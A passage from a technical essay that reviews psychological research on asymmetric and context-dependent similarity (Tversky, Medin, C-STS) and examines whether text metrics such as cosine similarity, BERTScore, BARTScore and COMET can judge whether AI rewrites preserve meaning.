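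Evers and Lakens registered their plans in advance and repeated both experiments, each with a group of Dutch students and a group of online workers in the United States. They updated the countries because some no longer existed. Participants first chose the most similar option, as in the original experiments, and then ranked all three. In the table, a positive shift is in the direction Tversky predicted.

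| Material and participants | Shift in choices, for the two fixed options | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 254 students | −6.3 and 0.8 points | −2.9 points |
| Faces, 202 online workers | 13.8 and 22.7 points | 17.5 points |
| Countries, 198 students | 5.6 and 9.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Countries, 201 online workers | 1.2 and 7.4 points | 1.2 points |

Evers and Lakens estimated an average shift in choices of 4.75%, smaller than Tversky's but reliably above zero. (They report his result for countries as about 12 points, not 9.) In the rankings, the combined effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.25, which is consistent with either no effect or a small one.

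The result from online workers who saw faces is the exception. Evers and Lakens suggest that it may be a false positive, or that diagnosticity operates only when people can see the relevant features rather than having to recall them. Tversky's results with faces give some support to the second explanation, because they stay significant under a correction that overstates substitution. Evers and Lakens also reviewed six datasets from earlier replication attempts. Four showed no reliable effect, and two, from experiments with different designs, showed small effects. In one of those two, people ranked the option that Tversky's theory favours above another in 55% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

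Tversky also reported an extension effect, which substitution cannot explain because people gave ratings instead of choosing. A feature shared by every object in a set has no diagnostic value, but it gains some when objects without the feature are added. The objects that share it should then seem more similar. Lennart Sjöberg had found that people rated string instruments as more alike after he added a clarinet to the set. A simpler explanation for his result is that people may aim for the same average rating in any list. Pairs that include the clarinet are less alike, so they get low ratings, and the string pairs need higher ones to keep the average the same.

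Tversky avoided this by having people rate only neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Some groups rated eight European pairs or eight American pairs, and others rated four of each. Average similarity was higher in the mixed lists, where being European or American could distinguish some pairs from others. However, the result is borderline, because with 16 pairs, his t value of 2.11 passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test.

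Diagnosticity is therefore a weak reason to expect cosine similarity to score texts inaccurately. Automatic checks usually compare one output with one source, and the best evidence suggests that seeing a third text would barely change people's opinion of such a pair. Substitution matters when developers collect human judgments to test a metric. If reviewers choose which of three rewrites is closest to the source and two are nearly identical, those two will split the vote, and the third may win even though most reviewers think it is the worst match.

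### Rating similarity and rating difference

People can judge one pair to be both more similar and more different than another, depending on which question they are asked. Tversky gave Israeli participants two pairs of countries at a time, one well known to them and one less familiar. One group of 30 chose the pair whose members were more similar, and another group of 30 chose the pair whose members were more different. When the choice was between West and East Germany, then separate states, and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the two Germanys as more similar, and 70% of the second group chose them as more different.

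If the two tasks were exact opposites, those percentages would add up to 100. Their sum was 137 for the Germanys and averaged 113.5 over 20 sets. Each person chose between only two pairs, so no third option could have drawn choices away from either one.

Tversky's explanation was that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity, and more to distinctive ones when judging difference. His participants knew a lot about the two Germanys, so they could think of many features of both kinds. Suppose they think of 10 shared and 8 distinctive features for the Germanys, but only 4 shared and 3 distinctive for Ceylon and Nepal. If shared features count double in judging similarity, the Germanys score (2 × 10) − 8 = 12 and the other pair (2 × 4) − 3 = 5. If shared features count half in judging difference, the scores are 8 − (0.5 × 10) = 3 and 3 − (0.5 × 4) = 1, so the better-known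 pair scores higher on both similarity and difference.

The exception is limited. When Tversky collected ordinary ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries, the two correlated at −0.98, the same figure as in an earlier experiment with letters. A drift guard that computes difference as 1 minus similarity therefore fits how people usually rate things fairly well. The exception should appear mainly when people choose between two pairs and know much more about one than the other, for instance a long document with its summary and a short sentence with its paraphrase. A reviewer looking for what stayed the same might choose the long pair, and so might a reviewer looking for what changed, though Tversky did not test texts.

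### The respects in which things are compared

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "invidious, insidious, a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and raised a more basic objection to it. Any two things share as many properties as one cares to list, and differ in as many. A teaspoon and a cathedral, for example, are both smaller than the Moon and both smaller than the Sun. Goodman therefore argued that calling two things similar is empty until one says in what respect, just as describing motion requires a frame of reference. Once someone explains that John and Bill are similar because both are keen chess players, the word "similar" adds nothing.

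Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took the objection seriously because psychologists use similarity to explain how people learn, remember and classify. They agreed that similarity is flexible. In an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when considering them as pets than when given no context. Similarity judgments also vary with expertise. Novices group physics problems by surface features, while experts group them by the principles needed to solve them.

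They reply first that similarity usually combines many properties, and a list of respects does not determine how people combine them. A general claim of similarity also supports guesses about properties nobody has checked yet. Someone who finds an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake has a reason to keep away because it may also be venomous, a possibility that "similar in colour and shape" leaves out. They also reply that people do not always need someone else to name the respects, because comparing two things helps to select them.

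Medin and colleagues tested this second claim in three experiments. In the first, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One shape had three or four prongs, depending on whether a bump at the end counted as a prong. Students tended to say it had three when they saw it beside a shape with three clear prongs, and four when they saw it beside a four-pronged shape. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing agreed with the neighbouring drawing and 4.86 conflicted with it. The bias remained when students were listing differences, so it was not just a result of looking for things in common.

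In the second experiment, the 36 students rated the similarity of word pairs such as dogs and cows and listed what the two had in common. They were more likely to mention farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. When two judges agreed that a shared property suited one word better, that word was the referent in 368 cases and the subject in 312. The imbalance is slight, and the students had been told to consider the referent first, but it also appeared in a follow-up without that instruction. The direction of a comparison can thus influence which shared properties come to mind. Comparing items can also bring up properties that people leave out when they describe one item alone. When Medin and colleagues informally asked people to describe candy bars, nobody mentioned that cinemas sell them, yet this was the most common answer when people compared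 candy bars with popcorn.

In the third experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of word pairs on a 9-point scale, sometimes alone and sometimes with a third word on the screen. Black and white received 2.2 alone, but 4.0 when students also compared black with red. The rating for black and red rose less, from 4.2 to 4.9. Sunrise was rated more similar to sunbeam (5.2) than to sunset (4.6) when each pair appeared alone, but the order reversed with all three words in view, when sunset received 6.4 and sunbeam 5.1. Complete reversals like this occurred in only 4 of the 38 sets of words. Medin and colleagues suggest that the one difference between a pair of opposites dominates when people see only that pair, and that a third word draws attention to what the opposites share, though they admit that the exact interpretation is uncertain. Since students rated each pair, substitution could not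 have caused the change, so other items in view can matter when they alter the respects people consider.

When someone judges whether an AI system's output keeps the meaning of its source, the respects in which they compare the two can matter more than a slight change in rating. Medin and colleagues cite the linguist Charles Fillmore, who rated pairs of verbs and explained his reasons. He considered "acquit" similar to "clear" because they are synonyms, and "apologize" similar to "forgive" because the goal of apologizing is to be forgiven. Both judgments are reasonable, but only the first would justify replacing one word with the other.

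Goodman's objection therefore has some force against a bare similarity score. A developer who learns only that a rewrite has a cosine of 0.82 with the original cannot tell whether the rewrite kept the original's deadline. The purpose of a text often determines the respect in which it should be compared with another. "Take one tablet in the morning" and "Take one tablet at night" are equivalent for someone counting how many tablets to pack, but not for someone deciding when to take them, and a context-free score is the same for both people.

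### Sentences compared under a stated condition

Researchers have brought this idea to sentences in a task called conditional semantic textual similarity (C-STS). The older task, semantic textual similarity, asks people to rate how alike two sentences are without saying in what respect. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, argue that each rater then has to choose the respects privately. They write the overall rating as a weighted sum,

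similarity(s₁, s₂) = Σ wᵢ × similarity under condition cᵢ

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and differ from rater to rater. C-STS removes this freedom by stating one condition and asking for similarity under that condition alone, on a scale from 1 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent).

One of their pairs consists of "A windsurfer skims the water with his outstretched hand" and "The surfer is riding a wave with a mountain in the background". The pair is rated 5 under the condition "the base of the object", because both people stand on similar boards, and 1 under "the way the object is propelled", because wind moves one and a wave moves the other. If these were the only two respects, a rater could reasonably give the pair 3 overall by weighting them equally, or 4.6 by putting 90% of the weight on the board.

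Vectors could still represent meaning despite this dependence on context. As *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts, Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that geometric models can match human judgments very well if each context has its own weights for the dimensions. Suppose the first number in a toy embedding records the board and the second records the means of propulsion, so that the windsurfer is (3, 4) and the surfer is (3, −4). Their cosine is −0.28. For a question about the board, dividing the second number by four gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises the cosine to 0.8. The ordinary cosine score has no such weights, and real embeddings do not set aside one number for each topic.

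To build the C-STS dataset of 18,908 examples, Deshpande and colleagues took captions of similar photographs and removed pairs with very high word overlap or low embedding similarity, leaving pairs whose overall similarity was unclear. For each pair, a worker wrote one condition that made the sentences similar and one that made them dissimilar, and other workers then rated the similarity under each condition. The dataset shows that a stated condition can move a rating across the whole scale. It cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the workers were looking for conditions with opposite effects.

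Deshpande and colleagues measured models by Spearman correlation, which compares a model's ordering of the examples with the human ordering. The correlation is multiplied by 100, so 100 is a perfect match and a score near 0 means no relation. SimCSE, an embedding model, scored 88.1 on the older task but only 1.9 on C-STS, even though it received the condition with each sentence. Its training had not prepared it to use a condition. A score that ignores the condition is bound to do badly, since it must give the windsurfer and surfer the same value under both conditions. After training on C-STS, SimCSE reached 47.5. The language model GPT-4 reached 43.6 when given instructions and a few examples.

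Later systems barely improved on these figures. *PoLi-RL* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model for the task by reinforcement learning and reached 48.2, compared with 44.2 for GPT-4o and 42.9 for DeepSeek-R1. *Focusing Condition* (Cheng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings from a general language model without training it for the task. Adding the condition to the prompt raised their correlation from 3.2 to 36.2, and a further adjustment raised it only to 37.9.

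The low ceiling was largely due to faulty labels. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had four trained annotators re-rate the 2,834 examples in the validation set. The new label differed from the old one in 55% of cases. Some conditions did not suit a five-point scale. For example, two captions that each described one tennis player had a rating of 3 for "number of people", which the annotators changed to 5. Other conditions were vague, such as "the table", which could refer to the type of table or to its shape and size. For captions of two bathrooms, raters had to decide whether a toilet and a sink were enough to establish the type of room. The annotators discarded 214 examples whose condition was invalid, often because a sentence lacked the necessary information.

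The 55% disagreement rate partly reflects rules that Tu and colleagues had added, such as allowing only 1, 3 or 5 for yes-or-no conditions. Many labels would have changed even if the first raters had followed their own instructions perfectly, so the rate doesn't measure how many of the original labels were wrong. To improve the training data, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, used GPT-4o to rewrite unclear conditions and averaged new ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the original human ones. When they then checked 300 of the revised examples by hand, they judged 23% of the original human ratings inaccurate. About a third of those were serious errors, such as a high rating for clearly dissimilar sentences.

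Models look much stronger when researchers test them on the corrected human labels.

| System | Test labels | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE, trained on the task | original | 47.5 | Deshpande and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | original | 43.6 | Deshpande and colleagues |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | original | 48.2 | Song and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | corrected | 64.2 | Tu and colleagues |
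| Embedding model, trained on original labels | corrected | 68.5 | Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala |
| Same embedding model, trained on improved labels | corrected | 73.9 | Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala |

The original and new human labels correlated at only 49.2. A model that scored 48 on the original labels therefore matched them about as well as a second team of people did, although that team worked under stricter rules. The last two rows of the table suggest that better test labels made more difference than better training labels, since the embedding model had already reached 68.5 after training on the flawed ones.

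Telling people which aspect to compare reduces their disagreements about similarity but doesn't remove them. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala point out that when one sentence mentions two people and another mentions three, some raters treat the numbers as close and others as unequal. The condition "number of people" doesn't determine which judgment is right. A developer who wants human judgments about a rewritten instruction would have to specify both what must stay the same and how exactly it must match.

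Embedding scores may keep other weaknesses even when the respect in which two texts are compared is stated. Tu and colleagues turned each condition into a question, had GPT-3.5 answer it from each sentence, and compared embeddings of the two answers. The scores correlated with the corrected labels at 55.4, better than the original human ratings did. But for the condition "presence of meat", the answers "No meat" and "Meat included" received a high similarity score, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the shared word "meat".

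## Which metrics are symmetric and which ignore context

The argument's first premise, that the metrics are symmetric and ignore context, is true of cosine similarity and of the usual version of BERTScore, a popular metric that compares texts word by word. Some automatic metrics, however, give a different score when the two texts are swapped, and a few depend on the purpose of the comparison or on other texts.

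### Cosine similarity and angles

Cosine similarity is symmetric because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but the triangle inequality is less simple. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, points out that 1 minus the cosine violates it but the angle between the vectors obeys it. The angle between a and c can't be larger than the angle from a to b plus the angle from b to c. Schubert turns this into a lower limit on the third cosine:

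cos(a, c) ≥ cos(a, b) × cos(b, c) − √[(1 − cos(a, b)²) × (1 − cos(b, c)²)]

If a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do b and c, then a and c have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. This is because a cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so a and c are at most about 52 degrees apart.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the scores drop. If two scores are 0.8, the third must be at least 0.28, and if they are 0.7, it can be slightly below zero. Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia is therefore compatible with cosine similarity if the Jamaica–Cuba and Cuba–Russia scores are no higher than about 0.7.

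The limit also shows how small changes can add up when an AI agent rewrites its instructions several times. Suppose a check compares each rewrite only with the version before it, and every step scores 0.9. The second rewrite could score as low as 0.62 against the original, and the third as low as 0.22. The drift guard that Frias describes avoids this problem by comparing the rewrite with the original instruction.

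### How BERTScore works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed their metric to compare machine translations and image captions with references written by people. Ordinary embedding similarity merges a text's word vectors into one before comparing. BERTScore keeps them separate:

1. A language model splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector to each token.
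2. The software computes the cosine of every output token with every reference token.
3. For each output token, it finds the highest cosine with any reference token. The average of these is the precision.
4. For each reference token, it finds the highest cosine with any output token. The average of these is the recall.
5. It combines the two into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

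Suppose the output has two tokens, the reference has three, and the cosines are as follows.

| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output token 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Output token 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The best matches in the rows are 1.0 and 0.8, which average to a precision of 0.9. The best matches in the columns are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average to a recall of 0.8. One token can be the best match for several others. Here, output token 2 is the best match for two reference tokens. F1 is 1.44/1.7, or 0.847.

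Swapping the texts turns the rows into columns, so precision becomes 0.8 and recall 0.9, but F1 is still 0.847. Low precision suggests that the output contains something the reference lacks, and low recall suggests that the output omits something in the reference. BERTScore therefore computes directional scores, but a developer who looks only at F1 doesn't see them.

An optional setting gives more weight to rare words. A word's weight is −log of the share of reference texts in the test set that contain it. A word in half of the texts has a weight of 0.69, and a word in one in twenty has a weight of 3.0. If the third reference token above has a weight of 3 and all other tokens have a weight of 1, recall falls to (1.0 + 0.8 + 3 × 0.6)/5 = 0.72, and F1 falls to 0.80.

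Swapping this one pair while keeping the same weights leaves F1 at 0.80. But if a developer swaps the roles throughout the test set, the weights must be recomputed from the former outputs, which are now the references. If the third word is common in those outputs, so that its weight drops to 1, F1 rises to 0.847. With this setting, the score therefore depends on the other references in the test set and can change when outputs and references are swapped. The setting also makes little sense for checking a single rewrite, because every word in the only reference has a weight of zero. According to PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the setting is off by default because the improvement was not consistent.

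### The link to Tversky's ratio model

Precision, recall and F1 can also be computed from sets, such as the sets of words in two texts. They are then special cases of Tversky's ratio model, which weighs shared features against distinctive ones. Let s be the number of features the texts share, x the number that only the output has, and y the number that only the reference has. Then

precision = s / (s + x)

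recall = s / (s + y)

F1 = 2s / (2s + x + y) = s / (s + ½x + ½y)

The ratio model gives precision when its weights are 1 and 0, recall when they are 0 and 1, and F1 when both are one half. In the earlier example, *a* and *b* shared 6 features, *a* had 2 of its own and *b* had 8. With *a* as the output, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.43 and F1 is 0.55.

*Improving sparse word similarity models with asymmetric measures* (Gawron, 2014) shows that any two weights that add up to 1 give a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. The score is symmetric for every pair only when the weights are equal, as they are in F1. Choosing F1 therefore means deciding to penalize an addition as much as an omission of the same size.

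BERTScore's F1 resembles the set version but doesn't fit the ratio model exactly, because the ratio model uses a single quantity for what the two texts share and BERTScore has two. In the token example, the matches add up to 1.8 counted from the output and 2.4 counted from the reference.

Cosine similarity stays symmetric even when the two items being compared have unequal weights. In the vector version of the ratio model that Gawron uses, the dot product of two vectors measures what they share, and a vector's dot product with itself measures its total content. Cosine similarity first scales every vector to a length of 1, so every total is 1 and the weights cancel out. Tversky's contrast model predicts no asymmetry between equally salient objects, and scaling makes all texts equal in the total that corresponds to salience. In Gawron's word data, "boat" had 1,057 features and "dinghy" had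 113, but after scaling both totals are 1.

Gawron then tested whether unequal weights improve the match with human ratings of word similarity. On one standard list of word pairs, giving nearly all the weight to the rarer word raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.71, compared with 0.65 for cosine. That weight was chosen because it worked best on that list, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated, though unequal weights also helped on two other lists. Gawron links the result to Tversky's asymmetries. The improvement is evidence that the imbalance between two words matters, but it is not evidence that their order matters, because the measure favours the rarer word whichever comes first and so gives the same score when the words are swapped.

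### Metrics that depend on order

Search systems often treat the two texts differently because a short question and the passage that answers it share few words. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, calls search an asymmetric task and paraphrase detection a symmetric one. Here, "asymmetric" describes the texts rather than the formula, and many search systems compare the embeddings by cosine, which is symmetric. But if a model encodes questions and passages differently, swapping the texts produces two new vectors and usually a new score.

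Opitz and colleagues describe ColBERT, a search method that is asymmetric in two ways. It has separate encoders for the query and the passage, and it adds up the best match for each query token without doing the same for the passage tokens. A passage can therefore contain a lot of material that isn't in the query without scoring lower. That is reasonable in search, but if a rewritten instruction took the passage's place, it could contain an extra command without scoring lower.

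Other models read both texts together as a single input. This lets them compare the texts in detail, but the order of the texts can affect the result. Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, trained such models to detect paraphrases and tested every pair in both orders. A model based on BERT, a widely used language model, gave the same result in both orders for 96.6% of pairs of questions from the website Quora, 96.0% of pairs made by scrambling words, and 91.1% of pairs from news stories. Order changed up to 9% of results, even though the model's training data had included every pair in both orders.

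An evaluator looked at 30 reversed verdicts from each dataset. In 26 of the 30 Quora pairs, the questions differed in added details, pronouns or both, and missing details were also the most common category in the news pairs. The contrast model predicts that people will judge similarity asymmetrically for texts like these, where one includes something the other lacks. But Kumar and Joshi do not report which order led to which verdict, so the reversals may just be hard cases where a slight change could alter the verdict in either direction. Adding a training penalty for different confidence scores in the two orders raised agreement to at least 96.9% on all three datasets.

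*Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) raises the possibility that a model that reads two sentences together could classify them as non-paraphrases even when they are identical. Cosine similarity rules this out if the embedding model always gives the same text the same vector, because any vector has a cosine of 1 with itself.

Some metrics are directional by design, including those based on NLI models, which check whether one text entails the other. BARTScore, which Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, introduced, measures how probable one text is as a continuation of another. A language model reads text x and then estimates the probability of each token of text y, given x and the tokens of y so far. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

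score(y given x) = Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x)

The direction determines what the score measures. Scoring from the source to the output estimates faithfulness, and scoring from the output to a reference estimates how much of the reference the output covers. In the Ragas example, where the answer omits the Eiffel Tower's height, the answer is easy to predict from the reference, but predicting the reference from the answer requires guessing the height. Yuan and colleagues also offer a symmetric version that averages the scores in both directions.

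COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a machine translation by comparing it with the source and a reference translation. One version, trained to predict human quality scores, uses the element-by-element products and differences between the translation's embedding and those of the source and the reference. It also uses the translation and reference embeddings themselves, each with its own weights, so the two are not interchangeable. It leaves out the source embedding itself because adding it barely improved the results.

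A second version of COMET computes the distances from the translation to the source and to the reference, d₁ and d₂, and combines them:

score = 1 / (1 + 2d₁d₂ / (d₁ + d₂))

Suppose the translation is at distance 2 from the source and 1 from the reference, and the reference is at distance 1 from the source. The score is 1/(1 + 1.33) = 0.43. If the reference and the translation trade places, the translation is at distance 1 from both the source and the reference, and the score is 0.5. The score isn't symmetric, even though both distances are, because only one of the texts is under evaluation.

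A score can easily depend on the order of the texts, as it does in these metrics. The asymmetry comes from the texts' roles in search or translation or, for models that read both texts together, from input order. None of these metrics was designed to imitate the way people give more weight to the subject of a comparison.

### Two meanings of context

Once a model has produced vectors for two texts, their cosine similarity does not depend on why someone is comparing them or which other texts are under consideration. Context of this kind changed people's ratings in the experiments on similarity. Developers often describe modern embeddings as "contextual" in a different sense, because a token's vector depends on the rest of its own text. For example, "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a loan.

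Some embedding models are a partial exception because they accept an instruction, such as "Retrieve semantically similar text", along with the text. In search, developers usually add the instruction only to the query, so that they can store one set of passage vectors and reuse it for every task. The score then depends on the stated purpose and on which text is the query. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) states that an embedding model trained without instructions cannot follow one placed in its input, and *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) describes three widely used general models as unable to follow instructions.

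Even models trained with instructions may respond to them only weakly. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) tested eight embedding models with about 50 instructions on two tasks: finding the answers to science questions and matching sentences with their translations. For a task with k relevant instructions, the paper measured what share of the k best-performing instructions were relevant. Depending on the model, this share ranged from 14% to 57% on the science questions and from 33% to 65% on translation. On the science questions, one model's best instructions included the meaningless string "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm". Relevant instructions tended to score higher in all but one case, but unrelated ones often worked as well.

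Myntti and colleagues suspected that the usual tests were too easy because they seldom include texts that resemble the query but don't satisfy the instruction. They added a paraphrase of each query to the texts being searched. A paraphrase of a question doesn't answer it, but its similarity in meaning could outweigh the instruction. Further training with such paraphrases substantially improved the models.

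The results on conditional similarity are somewhat more encouraging. Cheng and colleagues found that adding the condition to the prompt greatly improved the match with human ratings. But an instruction includes only the context that the developer has written down, and standard checks such as LlamaIndex's grader have no way to include one.

| Metric | Does swapping the texts change the score? | Does the score depend on purpose or other texts? |
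|---|---|---|
| Cosine, both texts encoded the same way | No | No |
| F1 of shared words | No | No |
| BERTScore precision or recall | Yes | No |
| BERTScore F1, default setting | No | No |
| BERTScore F1, rare-word weights | Only if the weights change | On the other references |
| Separate query and passage encoders | Usually | No |
| Embeddings with an instruction on the query | Usually | On the stated purpose, often weakly |
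| Model that reads both texts together | Sometimes | Not in its basic form |
| BARTScore, one direction | Yes | No |
| BARTScore, average of both directions | No | No |
| COMET | Yes | On the source as well as the reference |

### How researchers collect human ratings

Researchers usually judge a similarity metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings. If those ratings don't account for the direction or purpose of a comparison, a metric that ignores both can still correlate well with them, and the test will not show whether the metric would fail when direction or purpose matters.

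The best-known ratings come from a series of shared tasks on semantic textual similarity (STS), which began in 2012. In *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) state that the task "assumes symmetric graded equivalence". They contrast it with entailment, where direction matters because a car is a vehicle but a vehicle is not necessarily a car. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, give the scale that raters use:

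| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The sentences mean the same thing |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent, but unimportant details differ |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing |
| 2 | Not equivalent, but some details are shared |
| 1 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic |
| 0 | Completely dissimilar |

The descriptions begin with "The two sentences are", so neither sentence is the subject or the referent of the comparison. Tversky's account and the linguistic one both predict little or no asymmetry from this wording. The ratings therefore suit a symmetric score, but they cannot show how people would answer a directional question such as "Does the rewrite keep everything in the original?"

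The difference between a rating of 4 and a rating of 3 depends on which details are important, and raters have to decide this without knowing what the sentences are for. The example pair for a rating of 4 is "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game". Whether the couch is important depends on whether someone wants to know where the boys are or only what they are doing.

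Ordinary online workers provide most of the ratings. In 2012, Agirre and colleagues paid them 20 cents to rate five pairs, collected five ratings per pair, and removed workers whose ratings correlated poorly with the organizers' own. For most of the 2017 test data, Cer and colleagues also averaged five ratings per pair. An average can hide disagreement, as *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) points out. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, but the second set might come from people who had different purposes.

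The choice of sentences may also have concealed asymmetry. Agirre and colleagues considered using pairs from entailment research, in which one sentence often contains much less information than the other. In one pair, the first sentence was about a newspaper naming a journalist kidnapped in Iraq as the freelancer Jill Carroll, and the second included only the fact that Carroll was abducted in Iraq. They left these pairs out because the difference in length might bias the task. The contrast model predicts more asymmetry for such unequal pairs. Agirre and colleagues also selected news sentence pairs with a spelling similarity between 0.4 and 0.8. A long instruction and a copy with one word changed would usually score above that range.

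Some validation data do have direction. Yuan and colleagues list several criteria that people use to rate generated text. Factuality requires every statement in the output to follow from the source, coverage measures how much of a reference the output includes, and adequacy requires that nothing be lost, added or distorted. An answer that leaves out the Eiffel Tower's height can have perfect factuality and poor coverage. Translation ratings also have fixed roles, since raters judge the translation and never the reference. But nobody collects ratings with the texts swapped, so these data don't show whether people would then answer differently.

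*Domain and Function* (2013) predicts that people's ratings of phrases with their words in the wrong order will vary greatly with the instructions. As support, it cites a 2012 task whose instructions stressed word order, and raters gave wrongly ordered pairs low scores.

Measuring the effect of direction requires separate ratings in each order, which Tversky and Gati collected for countries. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) similarly compared the relations in two word pairs, with about 50 ratings for each comparison in each order. Some comparisons received different ratings when the order was reversed. For example, people who saw hairdresser and comb first might think of handling an object, which also fits a pitcher and a baseball. But people who saw pitcher and baseball first might think of playing a role in a sport, which does not fit a hairdresser and a comb.

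Five ratings are far too few to detect asymmetry in a single pair. The reliable asymmetries in ratings of countries and figures were about 2 to 3% of the scale, equivalent to 0.10 to 0.15 points on the STS scale. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a gap of 0.15 points in one pair 80% of the time would take about 700 ratings in each order. An average gap across thousands of pairs would be much easier to detect, but only if people rated the pairs in both orders and the researchers kept the two sets of ratings separate.

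## Similarity, equivalence and one-way entailment

According to premise 3, judging whether an output keeps the meaning of its source is a similarity judgment of the kind Tversky studied. The premise is mostly wrong about direction and partly right about context. A person checking an output usually needs to know whether the two texts are equivalent, or whether one follows from the other, and logic determines how direction affects each relation. But what counts as equivalent does depend on the purpose of the comparison.

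### Three relations between texts

Two texts can be more or less similar, but they either are or are not equivalent for a given use. Entailment has a direction. "The nurse gave Ann 5 mg of morphine" entails "The nurse gave Ann morphine", because the second sentence must be true if the first is. The second does not entail the first, since the dose could have been different.

Software that sorts texts into separate groups by meaning needs a relation with three properties, which Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, sets out:

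- Reflexivity: every text is equivalent to itself.
- Symmetry: if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a.
- Transitivity: if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c.

Entailment is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric. Two-way entailment is also symmetric. Cosine similarity above a threshold is not transitive. With a threshold of 0.8, a similarity gate could accept b as a rewrite of a, and c as a rewrite of b, but reject c as a rewrite of a. If the first two pairs each score 0.9, the third can score as low as 0.62.

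Equivalence is symmetric, so someone who says that a rewrite is equivalent to the original, but not the original to the rewrite, has made a mistake. A metric that reproduced this asymmetry would reproduce the mistake. People do make such judgments. Gleitman and her colleagues found that noun order affects responses even to sentences with "equal" and "identical". *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on contradiction, which is also symmetric, using pairs of mathematical sentences. In about one in ten cases, the models found a contradiction in one order but not the other, and the paper notes that human annotators of an earlier dataset were even less consistent.

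### Hard cases

Suppose an AI system rewrites or summarizes the instructions on a hospital ward. Instructions are neither true nor false, so the table treats each one as a statement of what the rules require or permit.

| Change from source to output | Does the source entail the output? | Does the output entail the source? |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| "Must call a doctor" becomes "may call a doctor" | Yes | No |
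| "May call a doctor" becomes "must call a doctor" | No | Yes |
| A summary leaves out a detail | Yes | No |
| A summary adds a detail | No | Yes |
| "Withhold the drug" becomes "administer the drug" | No | No |

"Must" entails "may" on the usual reading, because a rule that requires an action also permits it. Changing "must" to "may" therefore produces a one-way entailment, as leaving out a detail does. But the change removes an obligation, which could be dangerous, while a summary is often meant to leave out details. A developer can't determine from entailment alone which losses are acceptable. Many readers also take "may" to suggest "need not", in which case the two instructions conflict. Whether NLI models detect such changes in legal text has to be tested separately.

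"Withhold the drug if the pulse is below 60" and "Administer the drug if the pulse is below 60" are about the same drug, patient and condition. A person might reasonably rate them as very similar but refuse to accept one as a rewrite of the other. This case counts most strongly against premise 3, because a rewrite can completely lose the original meaning and still be rated very similar. The two instructions contradict each other in either order, so the problem doesn't depend on direction.

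### Ten claims and four

Direction matters when one text contains more information than the other, but the set-based F1 score is the same in either direction. Suppose one output repeats 4 of its source's 10 claims and adds nothing, while another repeats all 4 of its source's claims and adds 6. With claims as the features, the score is 2s / (2s + x + y), where s is the number of shared claims, x is the number found only in the output, and y is the number found only in the source. This gives 8 / (8 + 0 + 6) in the first case and 8 / (8 + 6 + 0) in the second, both of which equal 0.571.

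| | Output omits 6 of 10 claims | Output adds 6 claims to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the output's claims that the source makes | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Recall: share of the source's claims that the output repeats | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| F1 | 0.571 | 0.571 |

The first output might be a good summary, while more than half of the second is invented. A gate that uses F1 must accept both or reject both at any threshold. Better embeddings would not help if the two cases involve the same pair of texts with their roles exchanged, because every symmetric score, including cosine similarity from a perfect model, gives both cases the same value.

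This asymmetry comes from the information each text contains, and it would exist even if people's similarity ratings were perfectly symmetric. Tversky traced the asymmetry in his experiments to salience instead. The two can coincide. If each claim counts as one equally salient feature, Tversky's ratio model with weights of 0.8 for the subject and 0.2 for the referent gives

omission: 4 / (4 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6) = 0.77

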